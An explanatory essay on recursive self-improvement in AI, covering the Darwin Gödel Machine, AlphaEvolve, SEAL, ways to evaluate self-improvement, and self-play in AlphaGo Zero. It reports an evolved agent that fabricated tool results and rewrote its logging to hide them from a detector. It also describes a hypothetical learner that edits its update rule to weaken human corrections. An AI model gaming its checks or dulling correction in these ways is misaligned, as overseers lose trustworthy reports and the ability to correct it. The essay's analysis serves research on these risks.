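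His answer works as logic, but two practical obstacles remain. The harder one is supplying the axioms. In the thermostat's case, a little algebra proves that 0.1 shrinks the errors faster than 0.05 on any morning when the room has to warm by 3.6 degrees or less. Given an axiom that no morning ever needs more, the thermostat could prove that the new rule is better and adopt it. For a real house, nobody can honestly supply that axiom. The problem is worse for software built on language models. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool for running tests, which might help a coding agent in one set-up and confuse it in another. No known set of axioms describes a language model well enough to prove which will happen.

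The other obstacle is the time a search takes. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs and gives each a share of the time equal to its prior probability. In a language with $K$ instructions, a program of $l$ instructions might have probability $K^{-l}$. If the right program would need $f$ steps on its own, the search needs roughly $f \times K^{l}$ steps. With ten instructions in the language and a program twenty instructions long, the multiplier is $10^{20}$, and a computer that performs a billion steps a second would take over 3,000 years to run that many steps. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in order of complexity because the multiplier stays the same as the tasks get harder. The machine could rewrite its searcher to run faster, but the slow searcher has to find that rewrite first.

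People routinely adopt unproven improvements by trying them and seeing what happens, although Schmidhuber writes that "humans cannot do much either" when an improvement lacks a proof. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version of the Gödel machine remained elusive until capable language-model agents arrived, and the best-known design based on them does not require a proof.

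### Rewriting by trial

The Darwin Gödel Machine, developed by Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, is a coding agent that edits its own scaffold while the model's weights stay frozen. Like evolution, it tests changes instead of requiring proof that they will help.

The starting agent was deliberately crude. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files, which could only show or overwrite a whole file at a time. From there the system went through 80 rounds, each producing one new agent as follows:

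1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising children go on to a further 140.
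5. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

The system draws parents at random, with the chance of each proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solved and $n$ is its number of working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, against 0.047 for a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight drops to 0.045 and the weaker one becomes slightly more likely to get a turn. This matters because a change that lowers the score today can make a later change possible. The ancestry of the best agent includes two such dips.

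The main test was SWE-bench, which asks an agent to fix reported problems in real open-source Python projects and then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Performance rose from 20 to 50 percent. A second benchmark, Polyglot, uses smaller exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts missing:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
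|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The third row is the most informative. In that version, the agents being edited could change, but the original agent always did the editing. It still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, and letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11. In the full system, 51.3 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the original agent made every edit. Improved agents seem to have been better at modifying agents, but the comparison is not quite fair because the full run cost about $22,000 and each cheaper version about $10,000. The full run on SWE-bench also took two weeks, and the repeat runs that Zhang and colleagues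 report are all on Polyglot, where three of them averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3.

A human programmer would have made many of the same changes. The system changed its file tool so that it could show selected lines and replace a single passage instead of a whole file. It also added a routine that attempts a task several times and uses a model to choose the best result. Extra attempts use more computing, and the better agents were more expensive to run than the original, so some of the rise in performance is not improvement in the strict sense.

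The headline score came from the same tasks the system used to choose parents, and the model that diagnosed failures could see the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the changes and found no agent with memorised answers. Better evidence comes from tasks and models that played no part in the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a smaller gain than on the 50 tasks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's result. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 20 percent for the starting agent.

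Swapping the model gave equally mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 percent and the starting agent 19 percent. The Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini doing the exercises, scored 36.8 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost the same as the starting agent's 35.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues read all these results as evidence that the improvements generalise. Some clearly did, but many of those found on Polyglot seem to have addressed weaknesses particular to o3-mini.

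OpenHands, an open-source agent that human engineers had built around the same Claude model, scored 51 percent on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. Two weeks of automated search, starting from a much simpler agent, had produced one that performed about as well.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had filtered to remove unsolvable problems. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well, partly because frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faults can't easily explain the rise from 20 to 50 percent, since the first and last agents used the same weights and faced the same tests, but they make it hard to tell how good an agent that scores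 50 percent is.

### The agent that removed its own alarm

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tasked the system with fixing a different fault. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given a very long record of earlier work, it sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as plain text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed in a thousandth of a second, though it had run none of them.

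To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold insert markers into the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model wrote, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to one point per task for not imitating tool calls, and up to two if it also used tools every time it called the model. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification and told them not to change the markers.

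Over 150 rounds, the system found two promising agents. One scored 1.67 using legitimate methods, such as deleting a claimed tool result when no tool had run. The other reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had rewritten the logging code so that the markers the checker looked for no longer appeared. The model could still invent tool results, but the checker would not detect them.

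The agents cheated this way more often when they could see the checking code, but hiding it did not prevent the cheating because the markers still had to pass through code the agents could edit. Zhang and colleagues caught it by reading the changes, all of which were preserved in the archive. They also ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and reported no harmful or malicious behaviour.

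### Searching for better code

A system can also improve the software it depends on without editing its own scaffold. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs of almost any kind, including those that train the models it uses.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person first gives AlphaEvolve instructions for the task, a first version of the code and an evaluator that scores new versions. AlphaEvolve then has a language model alter some of the better programs found so far, scores the results with the evaluator, stores the best correct ones and repeats. It also keeps programs that vary in, for instance, length and complexity, so that its store doesn't fill with near-copies of one idea. The search uses two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one for more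 considered suggestions.

The evaluator makes the method powerful but also restricts it. When a program's speed and correctness can be measured automatically, AlphaEvolve can test variants without human judgment. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best known method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, multiplies 2×2 matrices with 7, so applying it twice takes 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and beat it in a fifth. However, the evaluator doesn't normally evolve with the programs. The user typically provides it, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

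Some of AlphaEvolve's discoveries feed back into Google's own computing. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google had already used the rule for over a year when it announced AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve also sped up a routine for multiplying large matrices by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. These are the company's own figures, and Google Cloud's product page repeats them without independent verification.

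This is a real loop, since Gemini models helped shorten the training of Gemini models. But the feedback is weak, because a training run that would have taken 100 days now takes 99 and produces the same model. The model gets better at proposing the next improvement only if people use the saved day to improve it, for example with more training or another experiment.

The routine's share of training time also limits the gain. If a 23 percent speed-up saved only 1 percent of the total, the routine must have taken up about 5 percent of training time, so even making it infinitely fast would save only that 5 percent. To halve training time, AlphaEvolve would need about 69 successive savings of 1 percent, each in a part of the process that engineers have often already tuned.

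The time saved for engineers may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising such a routine used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Those experts can then work on other things, including ideas that do change the model, though they still choose what to work on.

### Changing the weights

The most direct way for a language model to rewrite itself is to change its weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model writes its own training examples and chooses some of the settings for training on them. The paper compares the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. The method could help a model learn more from a small source, such as a staff handbook.

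To learn the contents of a short passage, the model first writes a list of implications, such as restatements and conclusions that follow from the text. Zweiger and colleagues call this output a self-edit. Ordinary training on the self-edit then adjusts a small set of extra weights, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

This inner loop runs inside an outer loop that teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model writes several for each passage, and each one produces a separate updated copy. The researchers test which copy answers best and train the model to write more self-edits like the one that produced it. More elaborate reinforcement-learning methods were unstable. As with Cursor's models, the data goes out of date, because a self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one.

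The model's accuracy on questions about the passages rose from 33.5 to 47.0 percent. Its own training examples worked better than ones written by GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model. Because the reward depends on how much this particular model learns, SEAL can tailor the examples to that model. GPT-4.1 was not trained to do this.

A second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which a solver sees a few examples of a transformed grid and must apply the same rule to a new one. Here a self-edit chooses options from a menu, such as rotating or flipping the examples, and sets numbers such as the step size. SEAL succeeded 72.5 percent of the time, against 20 percent for a model that chose from the same menu without practice and zero for one that did not update its weights. Zweiger and colleagues tested only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each, so 72.5 percent is 29 successes out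 of 40. They had selected puzzles that their small model could solve with the right settings. A hand-designed configuration still did better than SEAL.

The method takes a lot of computation for what it changes. With 11 practice puzzles and 15 self-edits for each, a single round of the outer loop trains 165 copies of the model. That is feasible with a billion weights and a few examples, but it would be very expensive with the models that companies sell.

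People also supplied much of SEAL. They chose the passages, wrote the instruction to list implications, provided questions with known answers and fixed the procedure that turns a self-edit into new weights. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data or rewrites the scaffold. Searching and testing so many possible programs is very hard, and like SEAL, the follow-up limits its model to writing training data and settings for a fixed update procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, can rewrite its scaffold freely but cannot change its weights, because Zhang and colleagues judged that retraining the model would take too much computing.

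### Editing the rules of the search

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose parents or which agents it kept in its archive. That code sits outside the agents, and its designers left it fixed to save money. Testing whether one search method beats another requires running both long enough to compare the agents they produce, and a single run cost $22,000.

Newer systems loosen this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* cites two that can edit their own self-modification procedure, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents (2026), and credits them with gains in more than one domain. Other systems change how the search judges its variants. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe the Huxley Gödel Machine, which estimates how productive an agent's descendants will be, so a mediocre agent can survive if its descendants look promising. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its evaluators along with its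 agents, but only in limited stretches, because agents can't make steady progress when the evaluation keeps changing.

If a system can change its own evaluator, it can raise its score either by improving the agent or by lowering the standard. This is a more general form of the problem of the missing markers. Most researchers have so far avoided the risk. Chen and two co-authors surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed outside standard, usually with people checking the results. Frontier laboratories may have gone further, but outsiders can see only what those laboratories publish.

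## What separates ordinary learning from recursive improvement?

Online learning and deliberate self-modification both improve a system through its own operation, and both can change a model's weights. They differ in how changes come about and in which parts of the system those changes can affect.

| | Online learning | Deliberate self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the learner, such as a stored estimate or a set of weights | any part the system can edit, including code, scaffold, weights and the learning procedure |
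| What prompts the change | each new piece of data | a proposal, often based on a log of failures |
| Who chooses it | a rule that people fixed in advance | the system, within the options its makers left open |
| Test | often only the next prediction | a proof, a benchmark or a trial run before the system keeps the change |
| Effect on later learning | the learner starts from a better place, but the rule stays the same | later learning improves only if the change improves the improver |

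Self-improvement is recursive only if it makes a system better at improving itself, which self-modification alone does not guarantee. A coding agent might write itself a tool for reading spreadsheets. This changes its scaffold and will help it with spreadsheet tasks, but its next change to itself may be no better than this one. Yudkowsky's definition of recursive self-improvement would exclude such a tool. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on a task.

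Genewein and colleagues argue that learning from data can be recursive. If a model writes training material that makes its successor better at writing training material, the gain carries forward even though nobody has edited any code.

### A thermostat with nothing left to gain

The earlier thermostat starts at 10 minutes per degree in a room that needs 12, so it is 6 minutes off on the first 3-degree morning. Each correction removes a share of the error equal to the step size times the square of the degrees. A step size of 0.05 therefore leaves 55 percent of the error, and 0.1 leaves 10 percent. A step size of 1/9 removes the whole error in one correction, because 1/9 × 3² = 1.

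| Step size | Error on the first three mornings (minutes) | Total error over a long winter (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6, 3.3, 1.8 | 13.3 |
| 0.1 | 6, 0.6, 0.06 | 6.7 |
| 1/9 | 6, 0, 0 | 6 |

Raising the step size from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts the error by 6.7 minutes. Raising it to 1/9 cuts another 0.7 minutes, and no further change to the step size can reduce the error. The first morning's 6 minutes of error remain under any rule, because the thermostat has to warm the room once before it has anything to learn from. So a system can improve how it learns and still run out of gains almost immediately.

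Finding one improvement also doesn't help this thermostat find the next. If it tests each new step size for a week, it needs a week to find that 0.1 beats 0.05 and another to find that 1/9 beats 0.1. It has no *recursive gain*, which *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines in terms of work. The gain is positive if a system helps make a successor that is more efficient at making the next improvement. The successor may need less work for a step of similar size, or make a bigger step with the same resources and information. Sunehag reserves "recursive self-improvement" for cases where such gains continue along a sequence of systems. Progress can speed up without any recursive gain, for example because more people and machines join the work.

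A slightly more advanced thermostat could achieve a recursive gain. Suppose its recorded trials show that the best step size is 1/9 when the room has to warm by 3 degrees, 1/16 for 4 degrees and 1/25 for 5. From these results, it derives a formula: the best step size is one divided by the square of the number of degrees. In a week that needs 6 degrees, it can use 1/36 without a trial, so its earlier work lets it make the next improvement with almost no effort. The gain ends there because the formula covers every temperature, leaving no further step sizes to find.

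### Borderline cases

Some systems are harder to place because one component can belong to both the learner and the improver. Two surveys from October 2026 deal with this problem in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, classify a component by its use. A model that predicts how objects move is part of the learner when a robot uses it to plan a grasp, and part of the improver when it generates practice for training. They describe the two kinds of change with a pair of equations:

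$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the learner in round $t$, $\varphi_t$ is the improver, and $D_t$ is the new experience. In the first equation, the improver updates the learner through the operation $U$. In the second, another procedure $R$, the reviser, updates the improver. Ordinary learning uses only the first equation, so $\varphi$ stays the same. In the thermostat, $x$ is the estimate, $\varphi$ is the correction rule with its step size, and $R$ is the routine that tries new step sizes.

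A language model that learns within its prompt carries nothing over to the next task. After reading three worked examples, it may handle a fourth case better, but its weights stay the same and the gain disappears with the prompt. The model uses an ability it gained in training but does not revise it. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a similar method for robots, infers current conditions from the robot's recent movements and does not retain what it learns.

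Meta-learning means training over many tasks so that a system learns new ones faster. One method, MAML, finds starting weights from which a system can learn a new task in a few steps of ordinary training. This is like a factory that studies thousands of rooms and sets the thermostat's first estimate at 11.5 instead of 10. In a room that needs 12, the first prediction is then only 1.5 minutes short, but the thermostat still corrects its estimate by the old rule. Such a starting point does not improve the learning process itself, though *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a benefit to later learning.

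With a learned optimiser, training produces the update rule that people would otherwise write by hand. One such system, DiscoRL, learned its rule across many agents and environments, and the rule was then applied to benchmarks that had not been used to discover it. If a learner trained with the new rule does better than an identical learner trained with the old one, the update rule has improved, but the process that discovered it remains as its designers wrote it.

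An agent with stored notes may be the hardest case to classify, because the same file may hold notes of different kinds. A note that a client writes dates in the American order helps with that client's files, so it belongs to the learner. A note advising the agent to read the failed test before editing, because five blind edits made things worse, changes how the agent learns from its next failure, so it belongs to the improver. A note about how to write better advice of this kind would also affect the reviser.

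A system can be recursive even if the software that stores and retrieves its notes is fixed. Luo and colleagues argue that a reviser trained by a fixed recipe on its own past repairs can still count as recursive, because recursion depends on which parts change with experience. Almost every real system has some part it cannot change, so a rule requiring every part to be changeable would exclude nearly all of them.

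### Is self-modification only continual learning?

One could object that self-modification is only a new name for continual learning, which already studies systems that adapt over a long series of tasks. Mathematically, the objection is strong, because we can treat the learner and the improver as one larger learner, with the reviser as its fixed update rule. The thermostat then learns two numbers instead of one, a warming time and a step size.

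Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, concede that some self-edits count as online or continual learning, but argue that self-editing and continual learning differ in what a safety analysis has to examine. Continual learning typically treats the learning mechanism as fixed or under outside control. For example, researchers can keep a network able to learn by resetting little-used units, as Dohare and colleagues did in their plasticity experiments. If the agent can alter or bypass the resetting, anyone checking its safety must also ask what it will do to its own ability to learn.

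Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a learner that receives a task reward and corrections from people. Suppose it can edit its update rule, and each edit gives the corrections a little less weight. The learner still performs well and keeps updating, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. Standard regret guarantees don't cover this case because they assume a specified update rule.

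Wang and colleagues also ran a small experiment, which they describe as a toy example, on an artificial classification task. They stopped one learner's training at a set limit and let another continue. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 percent, but the benefit from an identical batch of corrections was 0.0050 for the stopped learner and 0.0044 for the other. That difference is much smaller than the reported spread of 0.003 to 0.004 around each figure. Neither learner edited its own update rule, so the experiment also does not show that self-modification makes systems harder to correct.

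Their reply still answers the objection in practice. Describing the whole system as one big learner may be correct, but it hides whether the system can change how it responds to correction. Luo and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from robotics. They treat recursive self-improvement as a level that systems built with reinforcement learning, meta-learning or other methods might reach, rather than a further method. A robot that tunes its grasp under a fixed penalty for slipping is improving its behaviour, however many rounds it runs, while a search that revises the penalty is improving the process by which the robot learns.

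### How an experiment could show recursion

Han and colleagues grade the evidence for a claim of self-improvement on a scale from L0 to L3:

| Level | Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The system adapts during one attempt | Feedback changes the attempt, and the change disappears at the reset |
| L1 | The system keeps a new capability | Later, independent attempts go better |
| L2 | The system inherits a revised improver | The system makes the revision, keeps it and uses it in later updates |
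| L3 | The revised improver is better | It produces larger gains than the old one from the same starting learner, with equal budgets and independent tests |

A system can reach L2 with a revision that makes later learning worse. To reach L3, it has to show a benefit. The gain $G$ from an improver $\varphi$ is the learner's performance after the improver has worked on it, minus its performance at the start:

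$$G(\varphi) = J\big(U_{\varphi}^{B}(x_0)\big) - J(x_0), \qquad \Delta G = \mathbb{E}\big[G(\varphi') - G(\varphi)\big]$$

$J$ is performance on tasks excluded from learning, $x_0$ is the starting learner, $B$ is the budget, and $\varphi'$ is the revised improver. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over starting learners, groups of tasks and repeated runs.

For the thermostat, performance is the negative of the prediction error in minutes, and the budget is one correction. The room again has to warm by 3 degrees, and the first error is 6 minutes. The old step size of 0.05 reduces the error to 3.3 minutes, a gain of 2.7, while a step size of 0.1 reduces it to 0.6 minutes, a gain of 5.4. The difference between the gains, ΔG, is 2.7 minutes in favour of 0.1.

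The same revision fails when the room has to warm by 5 degrees, as in the cold week described earlier. The initial 10-minute error falls to 2.5 minutes under the old rule but grows to 15 under the new one, so ΔG is −12.5. A positive result holds only for the starting learners, tasks and budgets tested.

At 7 degrees, both step sizes make the error grow, but 0.1 makes it grow much faster. A thermostat that went back from 0.1 to 0.05 would have a positive ΔG even though its predictions were still getting worse. Han and colleagues therefore require the revised improver both to beat the old one and to produce a real gain.

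Comparing two improvers requires starting both with the same learner, because a system's final score depends on both its improver's quality and what it learned earlier. If a robot succeeds in 80 percent of grasps after its improver changes, that may be due to the previous month's practice. A revised improver may also work only with the learner it developed alongside, so Han and colleagues recommend testing each improver with several learners.

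The budget covers much more than computing. Han and colleagues list trials, robot time, computing for training and checks, human hours, energy and resets, and they want the budget to include discarded candidates. Sunehag also holds information fixed, because a hint from outside can save work the system would otherwise have to do. This matters for the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the model that diagnosed failures had access to private tests.

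Researchers can also compare the two improvers with two tests. The first gives both the same data and shows how well each uses it. The second lets each collect its own data within the same budget. A new improver that chooses better practice material would show little advantage in the first test but might do well in the second.

The final tasks have to stay hidden until nobody can change the improvers any more. A score that influences which version is kept becomes part of the learning process, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's headline score did.

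L3 shows that an improver has improved, but an engineer could have written the better version. Attributing the gain to the system requires records showing that it produced the revision and then used it. Even then, L3 corresponds only to the middle grade of self-improvement, because one upgrade is enough to reach it.

Luo and colleagues go a step further and test the reviser. (They call it the "improver", and call the procedure that trains the learner the "learning procedure".) They set two conditions, R1 and R2:

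$$\text{R1:}\quad J\big(I^{K_1}(F)\big) > J\big(I^{K_0}(F)\big)$$

$$\text{R2:}\quad J\big(\rho_{K_1}(I^{K_1},H)(F)\big) > \max\big\{J\big(I^{K_1}(F)\big),\; J\big(\rho_{K_0}(I^{K_1},H)(F)\big)\big\}$$

The reviser $I$ has knowledge $K_0$ before earlier repairs and $K_1$ after them, and $F$ is a set of new failures. $J$ measures how well a standard learner performs after training under the improver that the reviser produces. In R2, the reviser uses a record of repairs, $H$, to make a revision to itself, $\rho$.

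To apply R1, suppose a robot keeps dropping objects and its reviser has learned that many apparent misses are slips, which a camera may not show. Two copies of the reviser, one with this knowledge and one without it, then train learners on a new set of objects. The copy with the knowledge may have the robot collect force readings, while the other has it take more pictures. If the first copy's learners do better with equal budgets, the acquired knowledge has improved the reviser. The thermostat that worked out the formula for step sizes would pass R1, because a copy without the formula would have to go back to running trials.

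For R2, the reviser must revise itself once with its acquired knowledge and once without. The version made with the knowledge must outperform both the version made without it and the original reviser. The comparison with the original rules out revisions that change nothing. Our thermostat would fail because its formula doesn't help it find other formulas faster.

Knowledge is easy to withhold when it is stored in a file of notes, but much harder when training has spread it through a network's weights. Another control, which tests something different, is to keep the original improver throughout while the rest of the system develops. The Darwin Gödel Machine run in which the starting agent made every edit was roughly this kind of control. Even if that run had cost as much as the full one, it wouldn't have shown which acquired knowledge had helped.

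### Which systems pass?

Luo and colleagues find that existing robot studies provide evidence of better behaviour, benefits to later learning, and gains in the ability to make improvements. None of the physical studies they reviewed has isolated a gain from recursion.

Eureka, one of Han and colleagues' examples, uses the results of earlier training to rewrite the code that assigns rewards to robots in simulation. This revises part of the improver, but the search that proposes new reward code stays fixed. ENPIRE lets coding agents modify a robot's training software after real experiments. Han and colleagues see ENPIRE as a way for experience to change how updates are made, the kind of mechanism L2 describes. They also discuss PhysicalRSI 1.0, in which a model revises the software that controls a robot. Its leaderboard results measure the robot's performance, so a claim to L3 would need a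 separate comparison of improvers.

Luo and colleagues say that two purely digital systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and STOP, have "begun to approach" recursive self-improvement. STOP is a program for improving code, including its own. They cite both systems as precedents but do not claim that either has passed R1 and R2.

No system has clearly passed the test, partly because it is hard to run. A reviser learns from the history of its revisions, and in robotics each revision adds at least one round of learning with physical trials. It is also hard to start every run from the same condition, because putting a robot back in the same position may not restore a worn gripper or cool a hot motor. Software avoids most of these problems, so the first clear pass is more likely to come there, although runs as expensive as the Darwin Gödel Machine's would be hard to repeat with several controls.

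### Levels of autonomy

A different scale, with five levels, received more press attention in autumn 2026. It was proposed in "The Last AI Built by Humans", a preprint by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) covered it in October.

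The levels differ in how much of the improvement process the system controls. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026), a system at the first level carries out procedures that engineers designed, and at the second it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At later levels it decides what information or experience it needs and adapts after deployment. At the top level it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the five levels as control over execution, strategy, experience, adaptation in deployment and inherited improvement mechanisms.

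Anthropic has also described progress mainly in terms of autonomy. According to Chen and two co-authors, its account runs from people writing all the code, through chatbots and coding agents, to agents that train their own successors.

Autonomy and gain can each occur without the other. Luo and colleagues distinguish automation, which concerns who makes a decision, from learning, which concerns whether experience changes it. A thermostat that chooses its own step size every week without help fully controls that part of its improver, but once it reaches 1/9, it can continue forever without gaining anything.

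Imagine two laboratories that each raise a model's score by ten points, three times in a row. In the first, people approve every change, and the rises take 100, 80 and 64 units of work, with human and machine work combined at an agreed rate. In the second, models do everything, and the rises take 100, 120 and 144 units. The second laboratory ranks higher for autonomy, but only the first has a positive recursive gain. The second may still finish sooner if its machines work day and night. Sunehag makes a similar point about AI companies, where the machine computation needed for each improvement can rise while the human effort falls.

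*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns that more AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained recursive process. The five-level preprint also allows for this by separating structural recursion from effective recursion. According to Han and colleagues, it also covers comparisons of old and new improvers under equal budgets. Quoting only the level omits this information. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) proposes another scale, for physical systems. According to Luo and colleagues, it reserves its top level for independently verified recursive gains.

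A single level may also be too coarse to describe a whole research project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a language model for mathematics and search, rates its developers' use of AI on a separate five-level scale of autonomy. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, where AI works independently towards goals that people set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm stayed around level 2 and never rose above level 3. In that project, people kept the most control over the decisions that most directly determine how a later model learns.

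## Can a system keep improving on data it generates itself?

The thermostat in the earlier examples predicted that a room would take 30 minutes to warm, and its sensor measured 36. If someone disconnects the sensor and the thermostat records its own prediction as the result, the error is always zero and the estimate stays at 10 minutes per degree. A language model that trains on its own text seems to be in the same position, because the text can only reflect what the weights already hold.

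Researchers nevertheless train models on self-generated data, and some of those models get better. This is of practical interest because good human text may run short, a problem that Genewein and colleagues think self-generated interaction data might overcome fairly smoothly. Yang defines a continually self-improving AI as one that must produce its own training signal and keep improving from it after it can learn nothing more from existing human data.

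### What a closed loop cannot do

The formal version of the objection is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to repeated training. Let $X$ be the truth about a task, $Z_t$ the model after round $t$, and $Z_{t+1}$ the model that results from training on text that $Z_t$ wrote. If nothing else enters the loop, then

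$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Each round can preserve what the model holds about the task or lose some of it. In practice it usually loses some, because the sample of text is finite and training is imperfect.

The limit changes if an outside signal $S$, such as a proof checker or a test suite, helps to decide what the model trains on:

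$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S \mid Z_t)$$

The last term is the information the signal provides about the task beyond what the model already has. Suppose a model must choose among four answers and has no idea which is right, so it lacks two bits. If it guesses and trains on the guess, it still lacks two bits. If a checker reports whether the guess was right, the model gains 0.81 bits on average. A quarter of the time the report identifies the right answer, and otherwise it rules out one of the four. The inequality gives only an upper limit, and a model that trains badly can learn less than the signal provides.

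The theorem also ignores the computation needed to use information. Anyone who can do long multiplication has enough information to find 37 × 43, but few people can give the answer at once. After working it out and memorising 1,591, they can. Classical information theory counts the same information in both states because it assumes unlimited computation. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes an alternative measure, V-information, which counts only what a reader with limited computing power can use, so computation can increase it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a related measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Their example is a game whose rules fit on a page, though a program that plays it well is a large neural network.

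There are two answers to the objection, and they suit different subjects. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes between more computation, which gives better access to the consequences of fixed data, and observation or independent checking, which can add new information. For example, a thermostat can't work out how well a loft is insulated by calculation alone.

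### Go and chess without human games

The first way out has worked best in games. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Its neural network took in a board position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, using the network to choose which lines to explore. This search usually picked better moves than the network did on its own. Training then shifted the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimate towards the actual result of the game. The improved network made the next search better, which gave the network better choices to copy.

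The loop could run for so long because search improved the system's play so much. The strongest version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. On this scale, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days, played 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, the best earlier version, by 89 games to 11. In 2018 the same group reported that AlphaZero, a more general program, had learned chess, shogi and Go by the same method. At chess it passed Stockfish, a leading engine, after four hours, and in a match of 1,000 games it won 155 and lost six. During those four hours, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips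 were generating games, which would have taken a single chip more than two years.

A program can use the rules of a game to score every finished game correctly, with almost no computation, however strong the players are. The rules also specify exactly which position follows each move, so the program's simulations contain no errors about the game itself. Self-play always provides an opponent of about the right strength.

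Playing strength still levelled off. In chess, AlphaZero made most of its gains in the first few of its nine hours of training. The plateau probably had several causes. No program can do better than perfect play, the network had a fixed size, and the program searched a fixed number of positions. The designers also kept the training procedure the same, so the program got better at playing without getting better at learning. The 40-day version shows that the first plateau was not the limit of Go itself, but people had to choose the larger network and the longer run. A neural network can form its own features, which Samuel's checkers program could not do, and this made the plateau much higher but did not remove it.

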